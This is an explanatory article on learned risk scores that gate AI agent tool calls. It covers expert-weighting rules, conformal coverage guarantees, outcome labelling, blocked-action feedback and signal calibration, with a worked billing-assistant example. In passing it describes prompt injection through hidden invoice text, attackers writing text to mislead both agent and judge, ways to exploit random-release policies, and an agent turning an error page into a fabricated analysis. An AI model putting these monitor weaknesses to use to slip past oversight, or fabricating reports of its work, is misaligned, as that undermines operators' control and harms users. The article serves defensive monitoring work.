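# Risk scores for AI agent actions that learn from outcomes and carry coverage guarantees

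## What the score, the outcome and the guarantee are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions. Each action is a call to a tool, which is another piece of software that can, for example, send an email, write a file or move money. A tool call consists of an operation and some filled-in fields, so a payment call includes at least an account and an amount. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to pay an invoice. The agent reads the amount from an email, and hidden text redirects the payment to a new account. The resulting call is well formed, and only the account number is wrong.

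A risk scorer sits between the agent and its tools and gives each tool call a score from 0 to 1 before it runs. Based on the score, a gate lets the call run, hands it to a person, or blocks it. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. A trained model, the Guardian, scores each proposed step. Steps that score at or below a threshold run, and the rest go to another model that recommends asking the user, rethinking or stopping. Feng and colleagues set the threshold from past actions with known outcomes, so that on average no more than a chosen share of proposed actions both run and do harm.

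The Guardian is a single model that stays fixed after training. A scorer can instead combine several sources of evidence, adjust their weights as outcomes come in, and put an interval around each score to show how far off it may be. The reweighting comes from prediction with expert advice, a branch of learning theory. Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, introduced a rule called Hedge, using the example of a gambler who divides his stake among his friends according to how well each has been betting. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) uses the example of weather forecasting. Each morning, several experts state a chance of rain, and the learner combines these into its own forecast. The experts and the learner then each receive a penalty equal to the distance between their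 forecast and the actual weather. The learning half of the scorer works the same way, with risk signals in place of forecasters and harm in place of rain.

The interval comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s on. The theory behind each of these tools is mature, but researchers have applied them to agents' actions mostly in 2025 and 2026, so there is little published experience with using them together.

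### One pass through the loop

A hypothetical company's billing assistant makes 10,000 tool calls a month to look up invoices, send reminders, issue refunds and pay suppliers. One call in a hundred, or 100 a month, does harm. Five signals, each a source of risk evidence, give every call a rating from 0 to 1. The table shows their ratings for one call, a €180 refund to a customer's card.

| Signal | What it measures | Rating of this call | Distance from an outcome of 1 |
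|---|---|---|---|
| Tool type | How much damage this kind of call can do, and how hard it is to undo | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Amount | How far the sum lies from the customer's usual bills | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Payee | Whether the card or account is new to the company's files | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Outside text | How closely the call follows text from emails and invoices, as against the operator's instructions | 0.30 | 0.70 |
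| Pace | Whether the agent is making calls faster than usual | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The call then goes through the loop as follows.

1. The agent proposes the refund, and the scorer holds it before it reaches the payment system.
2. The scorer takes a weighted average of the five ratings. At the start every signal has the same weight, one fifth, and the risk score comes out at 0.20.
3. The scorer adds an interval. Its past errors call for a margin of 0.25 on either side, and since harm can't be less than 0, the interval runs from 0 to 0.45.
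4. The gate looks at the upper end. Suppose it allows anything below 0.5. The refund goes out.
5. Nine days later an accountant notices that the assistant had already refunded the same invoice. She records an outcome of 1.
6. The scorer compares each signal with that outcome and multiplies its weight by a factor that shrinks with its loss. Tool type and outside text were less wrong than the others, so they gain share, and the next refund gets a slightly higher score than this one did.

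An outcome is the harm that someone later records for an action. It can be any grade from 0 (none) to 1 (worst), but the billing example uses only 0 and 1. The scorer learns only from step 5. If the accountant never notices the double refund, the call is recorded as harmless, and the weights move in the opposite direction from the one they would take if the harm were recorded.

The score of 0.20 is a weighted average of warning signals, so there is no particular reason to expect one in five such refunds to go wrong. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, meaning that they matched how often harm occurs, they would average 0.01 over the month, because 1% of calls are harmful. A scorer that gives 0.20 to an ordinary-looking refund probably has a much higher average. It can still be useful, as long as harmful calls tend to score higher than harmless ones.

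### What the interval claims

The margin in step 3 comes from a calibration set of n past actions with known outcomes. For each action, the scorer computes a residual, the distance between score and outcome. The double refund has a residual of 0.80. A harmless reminder with a score of 0.05 has a residual of 0.05. The scorer then sets a margin at least as large as most of the residuals, using a counting rule with a small correction for the size of the set.

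How many "most" means is up to the operator, who chooses a permitted miss rate α. With α at 0.10, nine intervals in ten should contain the outcome. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write this property, marginal coverage, as

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $X_{n+1}$ is what the scorer can see of the new action, $Y_{n+1}$ is its outcome and $C$ is the prediction interval. "Marginal" means that the probability averages over all actions, the easy ones along with the hard ones. The interval around the refund ran from 0 to 0.45 and the outcome was 1, so it missed. That breaks no guarantee. An α of 0.10 permits about 1,000 misses in a month of 10,000 calls, which is ten times the number of harmful calls, and the formula doesn't restrict which calls the misses fall on.

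The 90% describes how often the method is right over many uses, not the chance that a particular interval is right once the data are in. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) explains this with a bet. Before seeing any data, a person could fairly offer 19 to 1 odds that a 95% prediction region will contain the answer. After seeing the data and the region, they may sensibly want to withdraw the offer, because a method that is right 95% of the time can still produce a region that contains every possible answer, which is certain to be right, or an empty region, which is certain to be wrong.

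Conformal guarantees are called "distribution-free" because they don't depend on the shape of the data's distribution. The residuals can be skewed, cluster around two values, or consist of thousands of small values and one very large one. The guarantee doesn't require knowing the rate of harm in advance or having a good scorer. It does require the past records and the new one to be exchangeable. Shafer and Vovk define this as meaning that, for any collection of values, all the orders in which they could have arrived are equally likely.

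A small example shows why that is enough. Suppose there are two calibration records and one new call, and their residuals are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80 in some order. If all six orders are equally likely, the new call has the largest residual with probability one third, whatever the three numbers are. By the same reasoning, with hundreds of records the new residual is among the largest tenth about a tenth of the time. The argument uses only ranks, so the shape of the distribution doesn't matter, but it fails if the orders aren't equally likely.

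Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are calls pulled at random from a single month's log. Calls in their original order usually aren't, because order matters within a run, the whole sequence of actions on one task. For example, the billing assistant looks up an invoice and then pays it, and the reverse order never occurs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that standard conformal methods don't directly cover runs in which each step depends on the history before it. The data also changes from month to month. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which proposes calibrating whole runs instead of single steps, points out that old calibration data may stop describing the agent when its tools, search system or users change. A scorer that keeps adjusting its weights adds another source of change, since last month's residuals came from a differently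 weighted score.

Short descriptions of such products tend to omit that a standard conformal interval does not protect against a change of distribution. Vaara's *Runtime evidence layer for AI agents under the EU AI Act*, the project page of an open-source tool that gates tool calls, describes "a coverage guarantee that holds regardless of the input distribution". This is correct in the sense that the distribution can have any shape, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the guarantee also holds when the distribution changes.

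### A regret bound and a coverage guarantee

A scorer of this kind can come with two theorems attached, and they are about different things. The regret bound concerns the weights. Regret is the scorer's total loss minus the total loss of the best single signal, which nobody can identify until the month is over. With $s_t$ for the score of call t, $p_{i,t}$ for the rating from signal i and $y_t$ for the outcome,

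$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |s_t - y_t| \; - \; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} |p_{i,t} - y_t|.$$

If the best signal's distances from the outcomes add up to 900 over the 10,000 calls and the scorer's add up to 950, the regret is 50, or 0.005 per call. Freund and Schapire prove that suitable rules keep the regret to roughly the square root of the number of rounds, as do Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues. Their proofs assume nothing about where the outcomes come from, so the results don't require exchangeability and hold even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

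That result only compares the scorer with its own signals, so if all five are poor, a scorer with low regret is poor too. A signal can also have low loss without catching any harm. In the same month, a broken signal stuck at 0 would lose only 100 points, one for each harmful call. It would flag nothing, yet lose less than both the scorer and its best signal.

The coverage guarantee concerns the interval. Low regret does not ensure coverage, even when the learning rule sets the interval's margin directly, so that regret and coverage refer to the same number. The usual loss is the pinball loss, which at α = 0.10 is 0.10 for each unit by which the margin is too wide and 0.90 for each unit by which it is too narrow. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which every residual has the same size S and the rule sets the margin at S + 1/√t on round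 t. The total regret is then at most 2α√T, or 20 over 10,000 calls, and the average per call goes to zero. Yet the margin is always slightly too wide, so coverage stays at 100% and never approaches 90%.

The plus gives too much coverage. If it is changed to a minus, the margin is always slightly too narrow and every interval misses. Total regret is then at most 180, or 0.018 per call, and the average still goes to zero as the number of calls grows.

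Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, show that low regret on the pinball loss implies marginal coverage if the data are independent draws from one distribution and the rule sets its threshold without using the features of the current case. The implication fails if an adversary can choose the data. It can also fail with independent draws if the rule uses those features, because they can tie the threshold to the outcome. People who plant text in invoices adapt to whatever gets through, so a billing assistant can't assume its data are independent draws from one distribution.

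The converse also fails, because a threshold can have the right coverage without its loss ever falling. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) gives the example of a sequence of guesses that lands above the target on odd rounds and below it on even ones. Used as thresholds, these guesses cover the target exactly half the time, as a 50% guarantee requires. If they stay a fixed distance from the target, the loss never falls.

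Angelopoulos and Bates (2023) note in *Conformal Prediction* that the coverage guarantee for conformal intervals holds even if the scores are random noise. Suppose the billing assistant's scorer ignored its signals and drew a random number between 0 and 1 for each call. Its losses would total about 5,000 in the month, against 900 for the best signal. The residuals would spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a margin of about 0.9 would give the 90% coverage. Every interval would then have an upper end of about 0.9 or higher, and a gate that allows only calls with an upper end below 0.5 would hold back all 10,000 of them.

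## Recording outcomes, including for actions that were blocked

A company has to define outcomes before it can record them. The billing company could grade each harm by the money it fails to recover, rather than recording only 0 or 1, so that a loss of €1,000 or more counts as 1 and the €180 double refund counts as 0.18.

That choice changes what the scorer learns. With an outcome of 1, the tool-type signal came closest with its rating of 0.40, and it gained share. With an outcome of 0.18, it has the largest error of the five, 0.22, while the amount, payee and pace signals, each at 0.10, are off by only 0.08, so the same refund now moves the weights in the opposite direction. A 0-or-1 outcome gives more weight to signals that predict whether a call goes wrong, while a graded outcome gives more weight to signals that predict how much damage it does. Either definition is defensible, but switching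 midway is a problem because the calibration set then mixes residuals that measure different things.

Someone also has to judge each outcome. For *AgentGuard* (2026), a study of learned guardrails for a coding agent, three reviewers independently decided whether the guardrails had helped, harmed or made no difference in each of 300 runs. Their agreement was 0.81 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Two language models that classified agents' behaviour in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reached only 0.58. On the same runs, agreement rose to 0.91 when the test was whether the agent's answer matched a known correct one.

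Where a fact can settle the matter, such as a second refund on the same invoice, it makes the better label, but some outcomes need judgement. *Judging facts, judging norms* separates predicting the facts of a case from predicting how people would judge them, and criticises the habit of using factual labels to train systems that predict judgements. For example, a company's records can show that a supplier's account is new, but not whether the assistant should have paid it without asking.

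### Harm that nobody records

"The tool returned no error" is the easiest label to record, but it is a poor one because many harmful calls run without errors. The payment system, for example, issued the double refund exactly as the assistant asked.

Tools also fail without reporting an error. In *SilentProbe* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues sent deliberately altered calls to live commercial services from 27 vendors. When a service declared the rule for a field in machine-readable form, it reported an error for all 111 violations. When the rule appeared only in the text of the documentation, 44 of 61 violations failed silently. One people-search service returned 28,417 records for a company size of "51,200". For "51-200" it returned 160,884, exactly as many as with no size filter, and it reported success both times. Several of the researchers work for Monid, whose platform carried the calls,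 and the sample contains only services on that platform. Tests can miss failures too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 170 silent failures in 1,030 recorded agent runs, where tests passed despite security flaws.

The absence of complaints doesn't show that an action went well either. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in a personal-assistant agent that had been running since March 2026. The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person looking at the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while the automated checks kept passing through most incidents. In one case, a language model turned a logged error page into a fluent analysis of a "platform crisis", which gave a reader no obvious reason to complain. The evidence comes from one system, whose own operators classified the incidents, and it excludes failures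 that nobody has found yet.

Suppose all 10,000 of the billing assistant's calls run and half of the 100 harms are recorded as harmless. The broken signal described earlier rates every call 0, while a good detector rates every harmful call 0.8 and every harmless call 0.005. Their total losses, measured as distance from the recorded outcome, are as follows.

| Records | Good detector | Stuck at 0 |
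|---|---|---|
| All 100 harms recorded | 20 + 49.5 = 69.5 | 100 |
| 50 harms recorded as harmless | 50 + 49.5 = 99.5 | 50 |

When the records are correct, the scorer gives the detector more weight than the broken signal. When half the harms are missing from the records, the broken signal has about half the detector's loss, and the scorer shifts weight to it. The detector loses 0.2 on each of the 50 recorded harms, or 10 in all, and 0.8 on each of the 50 missing ones, or 40. The total would be 50 for any other rating too, because a higher rating lowers the loss on recorded harms by as much as it raises the loss on missing ones. Under this loss, rating harmful actions as riskier no longer helps a signal once half the harms are missing, and it increases the signal's loss if more than half are.

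The interval does little to reveal this problem. The double refund would enter the calibration set with a residual of 0.20 instead of 0.80, but the 50 wrong records are only 0.5% of all calls, so intervals that cover 90% of recorded outcomes still cover at least 89.5% of the true ones. Missing records affect a limit on harm much more. If a company sets its threshold so that 0.2% of calls run and do recorded harm, and half of all harms go unrecorded regardless of score, the true share is 0.4%.

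Some kinds of harm usually go unrecorded more often than others. Zanger-Tishler (2024), writing about criminal justice, points to research in which the observed label differs from the true one in non-random ways. Customers of the billing assistant complain when it charges them twice but not when it refunds them twice, so a scorer that learns from complaints will treat refunds as safe.

### How long to wait

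The accountant found the double refund after nine days. Suppose 60 of the 100 monthly harms come to light within a week, 85 within 30 days and 95 within 60. A company that closes its records after a week mislabels 40 harmful actions as harmless. If it waits 60 days, it mislabels only 5, but the scorer's newest training data is then always two months old.

A harm can be recorded as soon as someone finds it, but a call can't be confirmed harmless until the 30-day waiting period ends. If the scorer learns from each harm on discovery, as it did with the refund, and from each harmless call after 30 days, it learns only from harms for the first 30 days. The simplest remedy is to mark every call as pending and release each day's calls to the scorer together when their waiting period ends. Staff can still respond to a known harm immediately by changing a rule. If a harm surfaces after the waiting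 period, the company adds a correction to the record. The scorer can still learn from late outcomes, but the regret bound gets worse as the delay grows.

### Actions that never ran

When a call is blocked, no one can observe whether it would have done harm, which is the outcome the scorer needs. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so the recorded outcomes aren't a random sample of all defendants.

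This gap can make a learning scorer's mistake permanent. Suppose the payee signal is 0.9 for every call that pays an unfamiliar account, and the other four signals are 0.1 for these calls. With equal weights the score is 0.26. Adding the margin of 0.25 puts the upper end at 0.51, so a gate that allows only calls below 0.5 blocks them. Suppose it blocks 400 such calls a month, 40 of which would have done harm. The table compares the payee signal's loss on these calls with the amount signal's loss, under four ways of recording them.

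| How the company records the 400 blocked calls | Loss of payee signal | Loss of amount signal |
|---|---|---|
| True outcomes, if it could see them | 328 | 72 |
| Leaves them out | 0 | 0 |
| Records all as harmful | 40 | 360 |
| Records all as harmless | 360 | 40 |

The payee signal is wrong about 360 of the 400 blocked calls and should lose a lot of weight. If the company leaves blocked calls out, the signal loses no weight for these errors. If the company counts every block as a harm prevented, the signal gains weight from its false alarms. Recording every blocked call as harmless puts the signals in the right order here, but only because most of the blocks were mistakes, and it mislabels the 40 calls that were harmful.

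The quick-start code in Vaara's documentation, *Adaptive AI Agent Execution Layer*, reports outcomes only for allowed actions, and it reports a severity of 0.0 immediately after each one runs. A company that copied this code unchanged would record every allowed action as harmless and learn nothing about the blocked ones. One of Vaara's signals also uses how often the gate has denied an agent's earlier actions, so a wrong block can make the next block more likely.

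The number of actions a gate blocks doesn't show how much harm it prevented, because some of those actions may have been benign. *POLAR* (2026), which describes another gate for tool calls, lists 1,745 blocked decisions, but nobody independently labelled them as harmful or benign. What the agent does after a block also matters. In the experiments of *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), the agent still reached the result the user had authorised in 12 of the 13 cases where the defence blocked an unauthorised action, but in none of the 9 cases where it blocked an authorised one.

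Missing outcomes also make it hard to judge a replacement scorer. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a small-loans company on this problem. The company could look up repayment for loans that its officers had approved and the new system would refuse, but it had no repayment data for applicants the officers had refused and the new system would approve. The range of possible results is proportional to the share of cases that the old system refused and the new one would accept. If a new scorer would allow 250 of the 400 blocked calls, anywhere from 0 to 250 of those could be harmful. The possible values for the share of calls that would run and do harm then span 2.5 percentage points, when the overall harm rate for the company running the agent is 1%.

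Lakkaraju and colleagues narrow the gap in outcome data by using differences between decision-makers, since a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict one would have held. A company with a single gate can't use this method, because it has no outcomes from a more lenient gate.

### The apple-tasting model

*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) analyzes how this kind of missing feedback affects the number of mistakes a learner makes. The learner sees a series of apples, some of them rotten, and tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was rotten only by tasting it. For a gate, tasting an apple corresponds to letting an action run.

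Take a rule that sees every outcome and is sure to let through at most $M_+$ harmful actions and to block at most $M_-$ harmless ones. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, recount how the earlier work converts it into a randomised rule that sees outcomes only for actions it lets run. Over T actions, the expected number of mistakes is at most

$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T\,M_-}.$$

The square root comes from balancing the mistakes that tests cause against the wrongful blocks that happen between tests. Suppose the converted rule tests each action it would block by letting it run with probability p. These tests cause at most pT mistakes. On average it takes 1/p wrongful blocks before a test reveals one, and the original rule needs at most $M_-$ such corrections, which adds $M_-/p$ mistakes. The sum is smallest at $p=\sqrt{M_-/T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{T M_-}$. With 10,000 actions,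 $M_+=20$ and $M_-=4$, the original rule makes at most 24 mistakes. The converted rule tests 2% of the actions it would block, and its limit is 20 + 400 = 420 mistakes.

This bound assumes that some rule available to the learner is always right. Raman and colleagues show that with noisy outcomes the regret still grows roughly with the square root of T. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) studies learning from experts without randomness. In the simplest case, where one expert is never wrong, an expert gains weight each time it favours tasting but the learner discards the item. The learner tastes once the experts in favour carry enough weight. When even the best expert errs, avoiding randomness leads to more mistakes. With 10,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and 100 errors by the best expert, the formulas give roughly 1,000 mistakes without randomness and 400 with it, leaving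 out constant factors.

All these results treat blocking a safe action and allowing a harmful one as equally bad. For a billing assistant, the first error delays a payment, while the second may send money to a thief. The scorer needs outcomes for some of the actions it blocks, but it can get them without running those actions.

### Finding out what a blocked action would have done

The company can have a person review a call and the run that led to it, preferably without seeing the score or the decision, and judge whether the call would have done harm. At ten minutes each, reviewing 400 blocked calls a month takes about 67 hours. The reviewers are giving opinions about something that never happened, so those who share the gate's biases will confirm its mistakes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in some missing outcomes from past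 human decisions, assuming that experts who decide consistently are probably right. This saves work, but it also copies any error that all the experts share.

Replaying actions in a sandbox, a copy of the system where nothing real can happen, takes less of people's time. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents a set of formally checked rules for tool calls, replayed benchmark runs made without a guard and found at least 33 forbidden calls that had executed and changed something. But a sandbox shows only the outcomes that its copy reproduces. Li and colleagues point out that simulated tools respond as the documentation describes, and no documentation mentions that the service will silently ignore a field. A sandbox could show that an invoice would be refunded twice, but not that a supplier's new account belongs to a thief.

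Both methods become affordable if the company checks a random sample. Each blocked call gets a known probability π of review, and each reviewed call then counts 1/π times. This is inverse-probability weighting. With 5% reviewed, each record has a weight of 20, and the estimated loss of signal i is

$$\hat L_i = \sum_{t\ \text{reviewed}} \frac{|p_{i,t}-y_t|}{\pi_t}.$$

A call enters the sum with probability π and counts 1/π times when it does, so on average it counts once. Of the 400 blocked calls, the company would review about 20 and typically find 18 harmless and 2 harmful. With each weighted by 20, the payee signal's estimated loss is 20 × (18 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) = 328, and the amount signal's is 20 × (18 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9) = 72. These estimates match the true losses in the table but require about 20 reviews instead of 400.

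They match only on average, and in any one month the estimate can be far off. If the company selects each call independently, the variance of an estimated total is

$$\sum_t z_t^2\,\frac{1-\pi_t}{\pi_t},$$

where $z_t$ is the quantity it is adding up. For the number of harmful calls among the 400, this gives 40 × 19 = 760, or a standard deviation of about 28 around a true value of 40. In roughly one month in eight the sample contains no harmful call at all and the estimate is 0. The comparison between the two signals is much steadier. The true difference in their losses is 256 and its standard deviation is about 70, so a single month is usually enough to show that the payee signal is doing worse. A 5% sample can therefore correct a signal that blocks too much long before it can count the harm prevented.

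The same method can estimate unreported harm among the 9,600 calls that ran, but a uniform sample gives an imprecise estimate. If there are 30 unreported harms, reviewing 1% of the calls takes 96 reviews and gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 54. Suppose all 30 are among 600 refunds and payments. Reviewing 15% of those takes 90 reviews and reduces the standard deviation to 13. The other 9,000 calls still need some chance of review, even one in a thousand, because weighting can't correct for calls that had no chance of being selected. Harms that someone finds another way, as the accountant did, count once, and the weighted sample estimates the rest.

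Letting a random 5% of blocked actions run, as in apple tasting, is a simpler way to learn their outcomes, but it makes sense only where the worst case is trivial and reversible, such as an unnecessary reminder. For anything else, the company should have the call reviewed or simulated. With random releases, it would knowingly let through about two harmful calls a month and might not get the money back. Attackers could also exploit the policy, since someone who sends 20 fraudulent invoices, each with a 5% chance of release, has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

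### A guardrail that learns from user reports

Most companies will start with scattered complaints instead of a planned sample. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this situation. Its guardrail is a fixed language model that answers "allow" or "refuse". At the end of each day, a second model turns the mistakes that users reported into short written policies, and the guardrail receives the relevant ones when it judges later cases. Where similar cases have received opposite labels, the system adds narrower rules for each label.

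One or two reports could easily produce a bad policy, so LiSA counts how many reports support each general policy (s) and how many contradict it (c). The counts include the reports that gave rise to the policy and any later feedback. LiSA treats the policy's accuracy as unknown, with a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, and uses the policy only if the 5% quantile of that distribution is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the quantile is $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$. One supporting report then gives a success rate of 100% but a quantile of only 0.22. Four reports give a quantile of 0.549 and five give 0.61, so a policy with no contradictions needs five supporting reports.

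Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use, with 50 or 60 cases a day, on three sets of test cases about privacy and harmful requests. They scored the results by macro-F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that weights allow and refuse equally. With one of the two guardrail models they tried, the average rose from 0.818 without adaptation to 0.962 with LiSA. When they flipped 20% of the reported labels at random, LiSA scored 0.917 with its evidence requirement and 0.854 without it.

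The simulation is easier than real use because every case that the guardrail got wrong produced a report, including those it wrongly refused. The results therefore show that the method tolerates false reports, but leave open how well it works when reports are missing. The researchers note that real reports may also be late, correlated or systematically biased.

### What to write down

The company can't reconstruct most of this information later, so the scorer has to log it when making the decision. The table shows the record for the double refund, assuming the company reviews 5% of refunds at random.

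| Field | Entry for the double refund | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Call and run | Refund of €180, with links to the actions before and after it | Review, replay, and seeing what the agent did next |
| Signals | 0.40, 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.10 | Computing each signal's loss |
| Weights in force | 0.20 each | Reproducing the score |
| Score and interval | 0.20; 0 to 0.45 | Residuals and coverage |
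| Decision | Allow; limit 0.5 | Separating calls that ran from calls that didn't |
| Selection probability | 0.05; not selected | Weighting reviewed records |
| Outcome | 1; found by the accountant; 0-or-1 definition | Learning and calibration |
| Times | Call on 3 March; harm found on 12 March | Setting the waiting period |

The company has to record the raw ratings, from before the scorer combined them, so that when the weights change it can recompute what the current scorer would have given each old call and use the resulting residuals for calibration. Every record should also include the selection probability, even if nobody reviewed the call, because that probability may differ by type of call and change from month to month. Wu recommends recording how long each failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. For the refund, those entries are nine days and the accountant. From a few months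 of such entries, the company could work out how long its waiting period needs to be.

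## Choosing risk signals and combining them into one score

A scorer could use more evidence than the billing assistant's five signals. Some signals need only the name of the tool, while others need the filled-in fields, the earlier actions in the run, or the text the agent has been reading. A signal can't detect harm that shows only in information it doesn't receive, so the choice of signals limits what any combined score can detect.

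### What each kind of signal detects

The easiest signals to compute describe the kind of action: whether anyone can undo it, how many records it touches, and what it costs. They need no history, so they work on an agent's first call. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for tool-using agents, computes nine such features for a planned series of tool calls. They include the number of steps, the total cost, and whether any step is irreversible, touches sensitive data or deletes something. A logistic regression then weights the features, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability, which serves as the score.

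These features can't separate a harmful action from a harmless one of the same kind. Hossain and colleagues tested the whole NEXUS monitor, without the user's request, on AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful and 176 benign tasks that often use the same tools. It flagged about 124 harmful tasks and 120 benign ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are right. NEXUS had an F1 of 0.591, lower than the 0.667 it would have scored by flagging every task.

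Looking at the fields should help with cases like the redirected invoice payment. NEXUS has an inspector that searches the fields for passwords, sensitive file paths and suspicious addresses. Hossain and colleagues report that the inspector raised F1 on plans involving sensitive data from 0.273 to 1.000, but that removing it didn't change the total number of unsafe plans caught. These results can't both be right, because 19 of the 103 unsafe plans in the test set involve sensitive data.

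Other possible signals are an agent's record, bursts of activity and the agent's stated confidence, all of which Vaara uses. A record helps to distinguish a badly configured agent from a reliable one, but hidden text in an invoice can redirect an agent that has never made a mistake. A burst signal catches an agent stuck in a loop that issues the same refund fifty times, but it also reacts to the ordinary end-of-month rush and misses a single fraudulent payment. Stated confidence is the weakest of the three because it comes from the model whose judgement is in doubt. Vaara treats high confidence on a high-risk action as suspicious, but an agent fooled by an invoice and an agent paying a genuine supplier may both report 0.95 confidence.

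Some harm can be detected only from the order of an agent's actions. In one of NEXUS's test sessions, the agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it, and sends the contents to an outside address. On its own, the last call looks like an ordinary network request. When NEXUS judged each turn separately, it caught none of the 95 dangerous turns in a set of such sessions. After Hossain and colleagues added a memory of exposed data, accumulated permissions, repeated unsafe attempts and total cost, it caught all 95 and raised no alarms in 25 legitimate sessions. They wrote the sessions themselves with these patterns in mind, so the result shows that memory is necessary but is weak evidence of how often it would work on real runs.

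Language-model judges can read the user's request and the agent's sources, so they are the only signals here that assess intent directly. On 200 difficult plans, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.956 against 0.881 for NEXUS, but it took about 1.2 seconds per plan, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for NEXUS. The gap in F1 is hard to interpret because 165 of the 200 plans were unsafe, and flagging every plan would have scored 0.904. A judge also reads the same text that misled the agent, so an attacker can write that text to mislead both.

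The attacks a judge catches depend heavily on the question it is asked. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a guardrail system from Oracle, asks a language model three questions: whether a user's message contains an injected instruction, whether a tool's result contains one, and whether the user's intent supports a sensitive action. Further model checks compare messages with a written description of each agent's role. On OverThink, a benchmark whose attacks plant decoy problems to make an agent waste computation, the three questions alone cut the attack success rate from 34.5% to zero, while the role checks alone left it at 34.6%. On ACIArena, where injected instructions spread from agent to agent, the questions barely lowered the rate, from 24.0% to 23.8%, while the role checks halved it to 12.0%. With all checks running, the rate across six benchmarks fell from 27.1% to 4.8%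 for an agent based on GPT-5.6-Terra.

Next-state predictors are meant to catch harm that builds up over steps that look routine. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. A small neural network keeps a fixed-size summary of the run, predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to, and computes two scores from that prediction. The first score estimates whether the action itself does harm, and the second estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. The training target for the second score is 1 at the harmful step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before the harmful step, and 0.26 three steps before.

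Prediction improved results in Lin and colleagues' own tests. On a benchmark called ASSE-Security, DreamGuard raised false alarms on 9.8% of safe runs when it scored the predicted state, compared with 25.4% when it scored the current state. It is less clear how well the predictor transfers to other benchmarks. On held-out runs from SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, it caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs, and false alarms reached 29.4% on one of them. A company that adopts such a predictor will probably have to recalibrate it on runs from the company's own agents.

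### Putting the signals on one probability scale

The same rating can mean different things for different signals. For example, the 400 blocked calls had a payee rating of 0.9, but only 40 of them would have done harm, which is a probability of 0.10. If the scorer averages raw ratings, the signal with the largest numbers has the most influence on the score, even if it predicts harm poorly. Calibration fixes this by replacing each rating with the rate of harm among past actions that received similar ratings.

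Platt scaling does this with an S-shaped curve. For a raw rating x, the calibrated probability is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ax+b)}},$$

where a and b are the values that make the recorded outcomes most likely. With only two numbers to estimate, the method can work with few records, but it gives wrong probabilities if the true relation has another shape.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher rating never means a lower risk. It sorts past actions by rating and merges neighbouring groups wherever the harm rate falls as the rating rises.

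| Raw rating | Calls | Harmful | Harm rate | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 8,000 | 16 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1,000 | 24 | 2.4% | 2.25% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 2.25% |
| Above 0.6 | 400 | 48 | 12.0% | 12.0% |

The harm rate drops from the second group to the third, so the method pools them, which gives 36 harmful calls in 1,600. A rating of 0.5 now stands for a probability of 0.0225. With few records, isotonic regression fits noise. If the three highest-rated calls in the sample happened to be harmful, it would assign a probability of exactly 1 to every later call rated that high. In a rule that multiplies odds, no other signal could then lower the score. Limiting probabilities to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999 prevents this.

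Hossain and colleagues fitted both methods on 60 plans and tested them on 128 others. They measured expected calibration error, which groups plans by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its actual rate of unsafe plans. The error was 0.085 for the raw score, 0.013 after Platt scaling and 0.012 after isotonic regression. They chose Platt scaling as the safer option with so few records, which is reasonable, but they wrongly say it had the lowest error. The mean squared error they report for the Platt-scaled score, 0.041, is also too low to be consistent with another of their results. Used alone with a threshold of 0.70, the score missed 64 of the 103 unsafe plans, so it was off by more than 0.30 on each. Those misses by themselves would make the mean squared error at least 0.045.

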